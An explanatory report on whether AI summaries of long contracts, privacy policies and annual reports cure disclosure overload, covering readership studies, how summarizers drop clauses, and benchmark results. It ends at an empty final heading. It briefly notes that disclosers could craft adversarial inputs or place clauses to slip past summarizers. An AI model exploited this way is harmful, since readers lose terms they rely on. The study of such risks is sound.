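# AI summaries of long disclosures: do they cure information overload or create a new place to hide things?

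## What is disclosure overload, and why hand the reading to a machine?

Disclosure overload happens when readers receive so much information that they cannot find or use the part that matters to them. It occurs with software licences, privacy policies, insurance contracts, company annual reports and long technical reports. The discloser, who writes the document, may state every relevant fact accurately, but most readers still learn little because hardly anyone reads it through. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now shorten these documents in seconds. A model doing that job, together with its instructions and surrounding software, is a summarizer. How much a summarizer could help depends on why people learn so little from disclosure, and researchers had measured much of that before the models arrived.

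### Why law relies on disclosure

Legislators like disclosure rules because such rules interfere little with private agreements. A cap on interest rates overrides the terms a lender and borrower would have chosen, whereas the US Truth in Lending Act makes lenders state the cost of a loan in a standard form so that borrowers can compare loans and decide for themselves. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 similarly requires sellers to write product warranties in clear language and let buyers inspect them before purchase. American courts also apply a "duty to read," which binds people to written contract terms they could have read, even if they never looked at them, as Benoliel and Becher describe in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (2019).

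Hardly anyone in this debate believes that most people read contracts, but the economic defence of unread contracts needs only a few who do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, trace this argument to a 1979 article by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde. A seller who cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones must offer everyone the same contract. If enough careful buyers would leave over a bad term, the seller loses more by keeping the term than by dropping it, and the careless buyers get the better contract too. Economists call the careful buyers the informed minority. Judge Easterbrook used similar reasoning in ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), where he enforced a licence that came inside a software package, on the ground that competition among vendors protects consumers.

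### How few people read

That defence depends on the number of readers, which Bakos and colleagues counted using records of every web page that a panel of US households visited in January 2007. Their 2009 working paper covers 45,091 households and the sites of 66 software companies; the version published in 2014 covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies. In both versions, only one or two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

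The rate depends on who counts as a shopper. In the working paper, it ranges from 0.05 percent of visits that went beyond a single page to 0.17 percent of people who began to pay. Visitors to sites offering free software, where some suspicion is reasonable, opened the licence in up to 0.22 percent of visits. These figures overstate readership, since anyone who kept the licence on screen for about a second counted as a reader. The median stay was 29 seconds, while the retail licences averaged 2,277 words, which an adult needs eight to ten minutes to read.

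Bakos and colleagues also estimated how many readers the informed-minority argument requires. Suppose a product costs almost nothing to copy, and every reader refuses to buy it without a certain fair term. Offering the term is then profitable only if the readers' share of all buyers is at least as large as the term's cost as a share of the price. They put the cost of a year of maintenance and support at roughly 20 percent of the price, so about 20 percent of buyers would have to read the terms, some 200 times the share they observed. The cost estimate comes from list prices and is rough, but even if it were ten times too high, the required share would still be about 20 times the observed one. Sellers may still behave well for other reasons, such as reputation, which they could not test with their data.

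The same records also show almost no shoppers learning about terms from someone else who had read them. In 148,552 visits, three shoppers reached a page on a consumer or review site with information about licence terms.

A web log shows whether a page was open, but not what a visitor noticed on it. To study what people notice, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network with clauses nobody should accept in its terms of service. The terms allowed data sharing with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Seventy-four percent of participants skipped the privacy policy altogether. Everyone had to pass through the terms, which take about 16 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three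 percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed the planted clauses.

The last figure is based on what participants wrote when asked about their concerns, so a student who saw the child clause, took it for a joke and wrote nothing would count as having missed it. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* reports that nine of the participants, all undergraduates, raised the clause. Probably few others noticed it and stayed silent, because the median reading time was 14 seconds. That median comes from a later paper by the researchers, *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), which reports a second experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required members to give up a kidney; 83.4 percent accepted them and four people mentioned the kidney. The 83 people who refused had spent no longer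 on the page than those who accepted, so careful reading does not explain their refusal.

Both experiments used an invented service inside a survey, where little was at stake, but a real case had a similar result. Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, describe how the software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward, possibly money, to a user who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the reward, which was $1,000.

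Making terms easier to reach changes little. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it, and that those who did read it were as likely to buy under a one-sided licence as under a balanced one. One obvious reason is the amount of text. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need 201 hours, or five working weeks, to read every policy they encountered in a year (cited in *TOSense*, Chen, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

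Difficult language is a less certain cause. A 2024 study by Yonathan Arbel, reviewed by a contract scholar who blogs as profhoffman in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, found that consumer contracts are, on average, about as readable as magazine articles. There is just a great deal to read. But a text can be easy sentence by sentence and still mislead as a whole. *Read but Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) asked about 2,500 American homeowners whether a typical insurance policy would cover various losses, and showed some of them the relevant wording. Seeing the wording improved accuracy moderately in some scenarios and reduced it in others. The researchers suspect that people stop early or misread, especially where a passage grants broad coverage and an exclusion later in the same section takes part of it back. A summarizer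 could make the same mistake, so it has to include the exclusion along with the coverage.

### Truthful concealment

A discloser can exploit information overload through truthful concealment, which means keeping someone uninformed without making a false statement, for instance by burying a fact in length or complexity. The second NameDrop experiment used a privacy policy of 7,727 words. Section 2.6, under the dull heading "Sharing Information with Affiliates", included a clause allowing the company to pass any data to third parties that assess people's eligibility, with possible effects on jobs, bank loans, insurance and international travel. The clause stated the terms accurately. One person in 500 mentioned a different planted clause in the policy, about switching on users' cameras and microphones, and nobody mentioned the National Security Agency, which section 2.6 also named.

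*The Myth of the "Opportunity to Read" in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar, 2008) observes that unread contracts create opportunities for the people who draft them. But not every buried clause is deliberate. The blogger profhoffman points to arbitration clauses so badly drafted that they hurt the firms using them, and suspects that much boilerplate is copied mindlessly into contracts. A clause that nobody planned to hide is still binding and hard for readers to find.

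Company reports can grow long without a deliberate scheme to lengthen them. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) examined 75,991 annual reports that US companies filed on Form 10-K, the yearly filing that securities regulators require. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, which would take over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the reports' words into 150 recurring topics and found that three accounted for virtually all the growth: the valuation of assets at current value, internal financial controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year a new rule on it took effect. Firms that a rule hardly applied to often complied anyway, with boilerplate. In *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing an earlier version of the paper,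 the same researchers add that the median report in 2013 repeated about 3,300 of its words verbatim from one section to another.

Other counts differ, but reports have clearly grown longer. According to a column in BloombergQuint, the typical report quadrupled from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017. The column also describes a study by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes in a report's wording predict the company's later share price, although the market barely reacts when the report appears. Even investors, who have money at stake and professional help with the reading, seem to overlook a good deal at first.

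### Three costs of reading

Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors’ Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, treat learning from a disclosure as an economic choice: people do it when they expect the benefit to outweigh the cost. Blankespoor and deHaan (2025), in *Information processing costs*, name three steps, each with its own cost: awareness (learning that a fact exists), acquisition (getting hold of it) and integration (working it into a decision).

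Suppose someone about to apply for a mortgage is joining NameDrop, a social network. Awareness means knowing that a social network's privacy policy might affect a loan. Acquisition means opening the policy and finding section 2.6. Integration means judging how likely the bank is to use such data, and whether membership is worth the risk. Rules that require sellers to post their terms online ease only the first part of acquisition, opening the policy. Bakos and colleagues concluded from their figures that the difficulty of reading and understanding a licence held shoppers back, rather than access to it, since it was only a click or two away.

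A summarizer clearly makes acquisition easier, and it may also help with integration if it has information about the reader's situation. Awareness is a harder problem, because readers can ask a good question about a fact only if they already suspect it is there. They depend on the summarizer to include anything they don't suspect.

### Machines that read for people

Software for reading contracts is older than the current models. In the 2007 records, two of the three shoppers who looked for outside information on licences were downloading EULAlyzer, a program that reviews licence agreements. Later tools include Terms of Service; Didn't Read (ToS;DR), a site that covers a fixed list of platforms; Polisis (2018), which used deep learning to analyse privacy policies; and Claudette (2019), which detects potentially unfair clauses in online terms. Chen and colleagues note that ToS;DR does not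 help with services outside its list, Polisis deals mainly with privacy and security, and Claudette's users have to paste in the text themselves every time.

General language models removed most of these restrictions, and on that basis the law professors Arbel and Becher proposed in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022) that machines should do the reading that consumers do not. Their "smart reader" can put legal language into simple words, fit the explanation to the person asking, interpret what a term means, and rank a contract against others on the market. The ranking may matter most economically, because a buyer who sees that a rival offers better terms can act on it without reading either contract. If enough buyers did so, the informed minority could at last become large enough to be useful.

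Their essay for a wider public, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, in The Regulatory Review, gives a worked example with output from an actual model. The source clause, from a tablet computer's licence, places the licence under California law, makes an exception for consumers in the United Kingdom, excludes a United Nations convention on the sale of goods, and provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. The model explains the California and United Kingdom provisions in two plain sentences but leaves out the convention and the survival of the remaining terms. The buyer in the example learns about the survival provision by asking what "severability" means, a word in the clause's heading. Someone who had seen only the explanation would have had no reason to ask. Few tablet buyers would be worse off for these omissions, but they illustrate the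 awareness problem in a passage chosen to show the technology at its best.

Arbel and Becher warned that the smart readers they proposed run on opaque models that sophisticated parties can exploit. Their shorter essay identifies the method as adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They wrote that the legal system is poorly equipped to detect or deter such attacks. They also expected mistakes, worried about bias, and thought consumers might ignore the tools even if they were free. They worried, too, that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early because a machine now reads the fine print. Their later test, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, found that models shortened contracts by about two thirds without losing much of the essential information.

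The evidence has to show which of two outcomes AI summaries produce. They may remove the burden of reading by showing the exclusion and the clause in section 2.6 to whoever needs to know about them, so that burying a fact in a long document stops working. Or a fact that readers used to miss on page forty may now be lost when the software splits the text, when the model selects what is important, because of the service operator's instructions, or because the discloser worded the clause with the model in mind. Each of these stages is a concealment point, a place where a fact can vanish without anyone stating a falsehood. Readers of a clear half-page summary may also believe that they know what a licence contains, whereas people who click past it know that they have not read it.

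## How does a language model shorten a document, and where can a clause drop out?

A summarizer shortens a document by extracting its text, fitting the text into the model's input limit, adding an instruction with a length limit, selecting content and rewriting it. A clause can drop out at any of these stages. This section uses an invented contract to show how.

Suppose someone buys a home alarm under a contract of 120 clauses, each about 100 words long. Clause 12, headed "Refunds", lets the customer return the alarm within 60 days for a full refund. Clause 88, headed "Activation", provides that "the Customer's rights under clause 12 end when the equipment is first activated." Customers must activate the alarm to try it, so the exception cancels the refund right for almost every buyer. The buyer asks a summarizer for a 15-bullet summary of the contract.

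### From the file to the summary

Software first converts the file into plain text. A scanned page may yield no text, a table may lose its rows, and the software may never fetch terms on a separate linked page. If the seller had put clause 88 in a scanned annex, the model might receive a contract with a refund right and no exception.

The text then has to fit the context window, the maximum amount a model can process at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an English word averages about 1.33 tokens, and lists windows from 200,000 tokens to just over a million, enough for *War and Peace*. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, takes a million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The alarm contract is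 about 16,000 tokens, less than 2 percent of that window.

Contracts of ordinary length therefore fit easily, but a service may still set a lower limit to save money. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. When a text exceeds the limit, part of it must be left out. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarizing the court files of American civil rights lawsuits, some over 500,000 tokens long, and cut oversized inputs by removing text from the end of each document. If a service accepted only the first 10,000 tokens of the alarm contract, the text would stop at about clause 75, and clause 88 would not reach the model.

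Next, the instruction limits what the summary can include. With 15 bullets for 120 clauses, at least 105 clauses get no bullet of their own and survive only if the model merges them with others. The instruction's wording also matters. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, for company filings, asking a model to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point preserves different content from asking for the most important facts, even under the same bullet limit.

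The model then writes the summary one token at a time, basing each token on the input and on what it has written so far. It selects and rewrites at the same time, and does not ordinarily list the clauses it left out. Without such a list, omissions are hard to check, because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*).

The order of the bullets can also separate a right from its exception. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human writers rearranged and shortened the source more than the models did. A summary that follows the order of the alarm contract would put the refund near the top and the exception, if included, perhaps ten bullets further down under "activation". A human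 writer would be more likely to put both in one sentence.

In the same comparison, people rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. A summary's coherence is therefore poor evidence that it contains the important information.

### Which clauses count as important?

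Choosing 15 points from 120 clauses requires judging their salience, or relative importance, which depends on what the reader wants to do. Doshi-Velez and Glassman (2025), in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector*, describe a case worker who reads a summary of a client's history. If the summary leaves out that the client supports a chronically ill relative, the worker may wrongly assume that the client has time and money to spare. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that leaving out a relevant fact can do much more harm than including an irrelevant one, which readers can easily ignore. In the alarm contract, a buyer who plans to keep the alarm for ten years may care most about price rises, while one who wants to test it for a month needs clause 88. The prompt "Summarize this contract in 15 bullets" doesn't specify what the buyer plans to do.

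Without better guidance, a model relies on whatever sense of importance it picked up in training. To measure this, Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, had 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They then checked how well each summary answered typical questions, such as which treatment a medical trial had tested. A model evidently gives higher priority to information that appears even in its 10-word summary than to information that appears only in the 200-word version. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, sections of papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics, and meeting transcripts. Eighteen experts in these fields separately rated how important each question was.

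The models' priorities matched the experts' ratings only weakly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.24. The best model reached 0.35, and a random baseline reached 0.22. Physicians, for example, gave a trial's statistical results the top score of 5, but the priority of those results in model summaries corresponded to a score of 2.5.

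Some of this gap reflects disagreement among the experts, whose ratings correlated at only 0.16 for the astrophysics papers. But the experts agreed fairly well about meetings, at 0.60, and the models still matched them only weakly. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, none of the documents was a contract, and rating a question is a different task from writing a summary, so the figures may not apply to a current model reading the alarm contract. But they do show that a model can write a good-looking summary with priorities quite unlike an expert's.

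Running the summarizer again probably would not help much. A model's ranking of topics was almost the same between runs, with a correlation of 0.98, although its choice of individual facts varied more. Asking the models what they prioritize was also unreliable. When Trienes and colleagues had them rate the questions directly, the ratings correlated at only 0.33 with what their summaries had kept.

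A person or model ranking each clause on its own could reasonably put clause 88 near the bottom. It has a technical heading, mentions no money, and matters only for its effect on clause 12.

### Three routes through the text

The simplest method is a single pass, which puts the whole contract and the instruction into the context window. Both clauses are then available at once, and a capable model can connect them because clause 88 refers to clause 12 by number. A good bullet would be "Full refund within 60 days, but only if you have never activated the alarm." The summary loses the exception if the model writes a bullet about the refund but leaves out clause 88 as a technical detail.

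Longer texts make this kind of connection harder. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models that look similar on recall tests differed on state tracking, which means following how something changes through a text. Performance on state tracking fell significantly as inputs grew. Recognizing that a later clause ends a refund right is a small state-tracking problem, though 16,000 tokens is near the short end of the range tested, where the task is easier.

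A second route, chunk-and-summarize, splits the text into pieces, summarizes each piece, and combines the results. It dates from the time of small context windows, and services can still use it for very long files or to save money. Suppose the software cuts the alarm contract into six chunks of 20 clauses and has the model write five notes on each. Clause 12 is in the first chunk and produces a note about refunds. Clause 88 is in the fifth, which the model summarizes without access to clause 12, so it cannot identify which rights are ending. It may write "some rights end on activation" or leave the clause out. The final step turns the 30 notes into 15 bullets without going back to the contract, so it cannot restore an exception that the notes left out.

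Belcak and colleagues note that condensing text always loses information, and that more is lost when the text already contains condensed material. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found that merging partial summaries or updating one summary piece by piece gave less faithful results than a single pass, in tests with models of that time such as GPT-4o. In *Reading Is Not Using*, a 2026 experiment with company filings, Liu and Liu found that the notes left out the crucial risk disclosure even when the filing was only 2,000 tokens long.

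But chunking can also improve coverage if the model is given a list of what to look for. Dou and colleagues had models go through court files chunk by chunk and fill in a checklist of 26 items, such as the parties, the remedies sought and any settlement. On average, the completed checklists captured 28 percentage points more of the items in expert summaries than the leading models' own summaries did. Part of the gain comes from length, since a completed checklist can be much longer than a summary. Still, an item called "limits on refunds" would prompt the model to keep clause 88, and the entries from earlier chunks would supply the information needed to interpret it.

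Retrieval, the third route, starts with a question. The software divides the contract into passages and typically converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then sends the model the passages that match it most closely. "Can I get my money back?" closely matches clause 12. Clause 88 contains neither "refund" nor "money", so it may rank below clauses about payment and never reach the model. The model would then answer yes and support that answer with a correct quotation from clause 12.

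How the software divides a document into passages also affects which clauses it finds. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports experiments in which embeddings depended more on the start of a text than on its middle or end, and retrieval worsened when the relevant content came late in a passage. An exception in the last sentence of a long passage on activation would therefore be harder to find than one in the first.

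Newer systems let the model search for itself. Dou and colleagues' agent can list the documents, search them for a phrase, read selected parts, and record what it finds. With such tools, a model could find clause 12, search the rest of the contract for "clause 12", and find clause 88. Belcak and colleagues tested models on seven sets of tasks, comparing this kind of selective reading with feeding in the whole text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher with selective reading, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher.

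These are strong results, but the tasks told the models what to find. The models read roughly the same amount of text as the documents grew, so they left most of a long document unread. That is efficient for a known question but risky when nobody asked about the important fact. An agent that stops after finding clause 12 appears to have answered the question. The awareness problem also remains, because a buyer who never asks about refunds learns about neither clause.

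### Does a clause's position matter?

In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models answered best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long input, and much worse when it was in between. They called this pattern "lost in the middle." According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), later researchers traced it to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input, which gives extra weight to tokens at both ends regardless of their content. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries, which represented the beginning and end of the source more faithfully than the middle.

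The effect of position is now much weaker in the best models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which answered the question, and moved that document through five positions. The gap between the best and worst position averaged 2.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 across four languages. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 8 points and reached 9.8 in Spanish. Models that write out long reasoning before answering showed almost no effect. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle through 97.5 percent of Claude's context window, although its questions named the exact drug, target and test, which makes a fact easier to find.

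The pattern can differ on other tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models from 2025 on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. When the models had to choose the right sentence to fill a gap, their error rate was highest for gaps early in the text and fell toward the end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise finds that the effect of position varies with the model, the length of the text and the task.

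Most of these tests have models answer questions. There is less evidence on summaries, and it is mixed. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion in every possible order. On one of three measures, the summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first; the other two measures showed no reliable difference. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also varied the order of news articles and found that a standard word-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, typically changed by less than 0.02.

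Clause 88's position, almost three quarters of the way through the alarm contract, probably makes little difference to a leading model's summary. The distance between the two clauses and the dull appearance of the second are more likely to cause problems. Position is a bigger concern when a service uses a small, cheap model or works in a language other than English, and a discloser who knew about the effect of position could use it to decide where to put an unwelcome clause.

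### Five kinds of error

A summary can go wrong in what it says or what it leaves out. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the summary's statements, and coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. The table shows five kinds of error, using more invented lines from the alarm contract.

| Error | Contract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a statement with no basis in the source | "Support is available by email." | "You can phone for help at any hour." |
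| Distortion: a change to what the source states | "The monthly fee may rise by up to 8 percent a year." | "The monthly fee rises by 8 percent a year." |
| Omission: important content is missing | "All disputes go to binding arbitration." | No mention of disputes |
| Decontextualization: a headline fact without its caveat, exception or comparison | "Repairs are free, except for damage caused by power cuts." | "Repairs are free." |
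| Loss of legal force: a plain word replaces a term of art | "Time is of the essence for all payments." | "Please pay on time." |

Changing "time is of the essence" to "please pay on time" in the last line drops a legal consequence, though the change looks harmless. In contract law, the original phrase generally allows one side to end the contract because the other is late, even by a day. A summarizer that replaces every technical term with an everyday one can remove such consequences.

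A reader can catch a fabrication in a summary by searching the contract for a supporting passage and finding none. Decontextualization is harder to catch this way. If the alarm summary lists a full refund within 60 days, the reader will find that clause 12 supports every word. The reader will discover the error only by looking for other clauses that limit the refund.

Models seem to leave out more than they invent, at least in legal summaries. In tests by Dou and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3 percent of the checklist information in the experts' summaries, even though its instructions listed and defined the items. Of the checklist information in the model's own summaries, 66.6 percent matched the experts'. The remaining third could include true details that the experts left out. For 10 of the 12 models, the second figure was at least 10 points higher than the first.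 The models, all from 2025 or earlier, did well on simple items found in nearly every case, such as the filing date. They often missed settlements, which are rarer and more complicated and can determine what the parties got.

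## How well do models summarize contracts and privacy policies?

Models keep most of the important content of consumer contracts and privacy policies, but they often drop a qualification that changes what a clause means for the reader. They are more reliable when asked a specific question that the document answers. Some researchers ask a model for a shorter or simpler version and judge what it keeps. Others ask set questions and count the correct answers, which is easier to score but doesn't show what the model would have mentioned unprompted.

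### Whole contracts

*How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, which Arbel and Becher drafted in 2023 and published in 2025, takes the first approach. They asked several models of the time, including Claude-001, ChatGPT-Turbo and Text-Davinci-003, to simplify contracts from large consumer companies, including Netflix and Google. Their prompt asked for simpler, shorter text that lost no information and kept the necessary legal concepts. They revised it repeatedly, according to an auto-generated summary on Arbel's website. Because the models could take only limited input, Arbel and Becher also built their own smart reader, and they attribute some of the flaws they found to splitting contracts into chunks.

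On average, the models cut the contracts to about 30 percent of their original length and the estimated reading time from 20 minutes 45 seconds to 6 minutes 6 seconds. The reported cut is 66.9 percent in the abstract of the later version, but only 49 percent in an earlier abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*. Neither abstract explains the change, but the choice of model clearly matters, since similar prompts produced texts of very different lengths.

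Readability improved less evenly. Arbel and Becher used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of schooling a text requires. The original contracts required 10 to 14 years. The models lowered this by an average of 1.47 years, and some made the text harder. The best model, Claude-001, lowered it by 5.6 years, to a grade level of 5.4. The abstract's claim that fifth-graders can read the simplified text is therefore based on the best model's result and omits the average, a small case of decontextualization. The models did consistently better on vocabulary, cutting difficult words by 61 percent on average.

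Arbel and Becher listed 11 "traps" for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and checked whether versions by ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude included them. Both versions covered most of the traps but omitted different ones, so a consumer might learn more from two models than from one. But Arbel and Becher also suspect that models systematically miss certain kinds of information, which a second model would not supply. The check was subjective and covered one company's terms, so it cannot establish a general rate of omission.

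The test was also fairly easy, because the models could write long summaries. Shortened at the same rate, the 12,000-word alarm contract would still have about 4,000 words, whereas a 15-bullet summary might have 300. A model that misses a trap in the longer version would probably miss more in the shorter one.

### Single clauses

Arbel and Becher then had GPT-4, a stronger model, simplify individual clauses that matter to consumers. The model didn't have to search a long document or meet a tight length limit, which are two of the usual causes of omission, but it still lost or changed important terms.

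One clause, from the Wall Street Journal's subscriber agreement, sends most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, and bars subscribers from jury trials and class actions. GPT-4 lowered the reading level from doctoral to eighth grade, but its version left out the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies, which is especially valuable to someone who has given up the right to a jury. It also made arbitration less prominent and changed the meaning of "intellectual property" and "equitable relief", a legal term for remedies such as a court order to stop doing something.

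Netflix's cancellation clause makes payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law." GPT-4 dropped those words and wrote that Netflix could not refund payments. A customer in a place where the law requires refunds could wrongly conclude that there was no point in asking for one. The omitted phrase determines whether the customer has a right to a refund, though it is common in contracts and may look like filler. Dropping it saved little space, since GPT-4's version was only 16 percent shorter.

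Airbnb's privacy policy lists the outside sources from which the company collects personal information, including fellow travellers, linked accounts and background-check providers. GPT-4 halved the word count and lowered the reading level to sixth or seventh grade. But its version left out that Airbnb may receive a user's friend list, and its wording could mislead users about their consent to background checks and how much information insurers share.

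GPT-4's versions of other clauses were better but still had problems. The Journal's agreement lets the publisher change its terms only if it communicates the changes, but GPT-4's version could be read to mean that no notice was necessary. For a clause on Amazon deliveries, the model wrote that goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier for delivery." This is accurate, but many buyers would not realize that they bear the loss if the parcel then disappears. In Spotify's limits on liability, GPT-4 replaced exact legal terms with looser ones and made the text slightly longer. Arbel and Becher warn that such substitutions, such as "follow-on" for "consequential" damages, could do harm if a court adopted the model's reading in place of the contract's.

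The errors did not consistently favour the company or the customer. The Netflix version took away a right that some customers have, while other versions suggested that a company needed the customer's active consent when it did not. Readers therefore cannot correct for the errors by assuming the real contract is always a little worse than the summary.

### Newer models

Leading models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and several later studies have tested them on contracts. Most measure extraction, in which a model finds and copies particular terms. Extraction is easier to score than free summarization, and a model that cannot find a clause when asked is unlikely to summarize it well.

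*A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared five general models with Olava Extract, a small model trained on contracts. The test covered 26 kinds of information in 24 contracts. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that it finds). A perfect score is 1. The table shows selected results.

| Information | Gemini 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Olava Extract |
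|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment (transfer of the contract) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Limits on liability | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Consequences of termination | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Dispute resolution | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Annual contract value | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Gemini 3.1 did much better than its predecessor on clauses that limit liability, the kind GPT-4 had garbled for Spotify. But no general model scored above 0.77 on dispute resolution, the category that would include an arbitration clause. The sample is small, and disagreement about which passages belong to a clause can lower a model's score even when it has found the clause. Still, the models differ enough that the choice of summarizer affects which terms a reader is likely to see.

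The cheaper models that a free service might use have particular trouble with privacy policies. *APPSI-139* (2026) compared a small model trained on expert-labelled policies with general ones, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and two open models with eight billion parameters. The specialized model did better overall. The general models struggled most to identify what a sentence was about and whether it concerned sensitive matters, two judgements a summarizer needs to decide what to keep.

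Another experiment, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), tested how well models know what contracts usually contain. Researchers hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts and had six models predict it from the rest. The models were right 87 percent of the time overall, with individual scores between 84 and 92 percent. They were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default, and less often when it didn't. The length of the contract and the position of the gap made no difference.

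This knowledge helps a model interpret badly drafted text, but it could also lead the model to describe the standard contract instead of the actual one. Readers most need to be told about unusual clauses because they wouldn't expect them. The experiment doesn't show that summaries have this bias, because the models were predicting text they couldn't see. It does show that models have strong expectations about the text and that those expectations fail on unusual terms.

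### Set questions

Giving a model a set question removes one of the hardest parts of summarization, which is deciding what is important. Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li took their questions from the law in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale* (USENIX Security conference, 2025). They identified 34 distinct clauses that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and nine US state privacy laws require in privacy policies, such as those stating which categories of data a company collects, how long it keeps them, and how a user can have them deleted.

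The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. For each clause, they gave the model a passage from a policy and had it check whether the passage contained the required content and copy out the relevant text. The test passages for about half of the clauses came from three existing collections of policies labelled by people. For most of the others, the researchers labelled passages themselves until they had 50 with the clause and 50 without.

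The model's F1 score averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.84. Previous methods averaged 0.74 on the tasks that earlier researchers had attempted. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.94 would mean the model missed about six of every hundred passages containing a clause. In a policy that included all 34 clauses once each, it would miss about two. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because half of the test passages contained the clause in question, whereas most passages in a real policy would not.

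Scores were lower when Xie and colleagues asked for details. The average was 0.88 for identifying which types of information a company collects and 0.84 for identifying why it shares them. For one of those reasons, personalizing a service, the score was only 0.54. So a model can correctly report that a policy explains why data is shared but get the reason wrong.

They also found that the model often missed clauses when given a whole policy, even though the policy fit in its 128,000-token window, so they split the text along its headings into segments of at most 1,000 tokens. This works for the same reason as the court-file checklists that Dou and colleagues used. Clause 88 of the alarm contract would still be a problem, though, because it depends on another segment.

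The questions came from laws that apply to thousands of companies, so Xie and colleagues could reuse them on the policies of 4,896 websites. Among the thousand most popular sites, the median policy had 4,820 words, compared with about 3,100 for similar sites in 2019. Microsoft's was the longest at 50,409 words. A fixed list of questions can also help readers check a summary for gaps, if the list covers the clause they need.

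### Where people and models disagree

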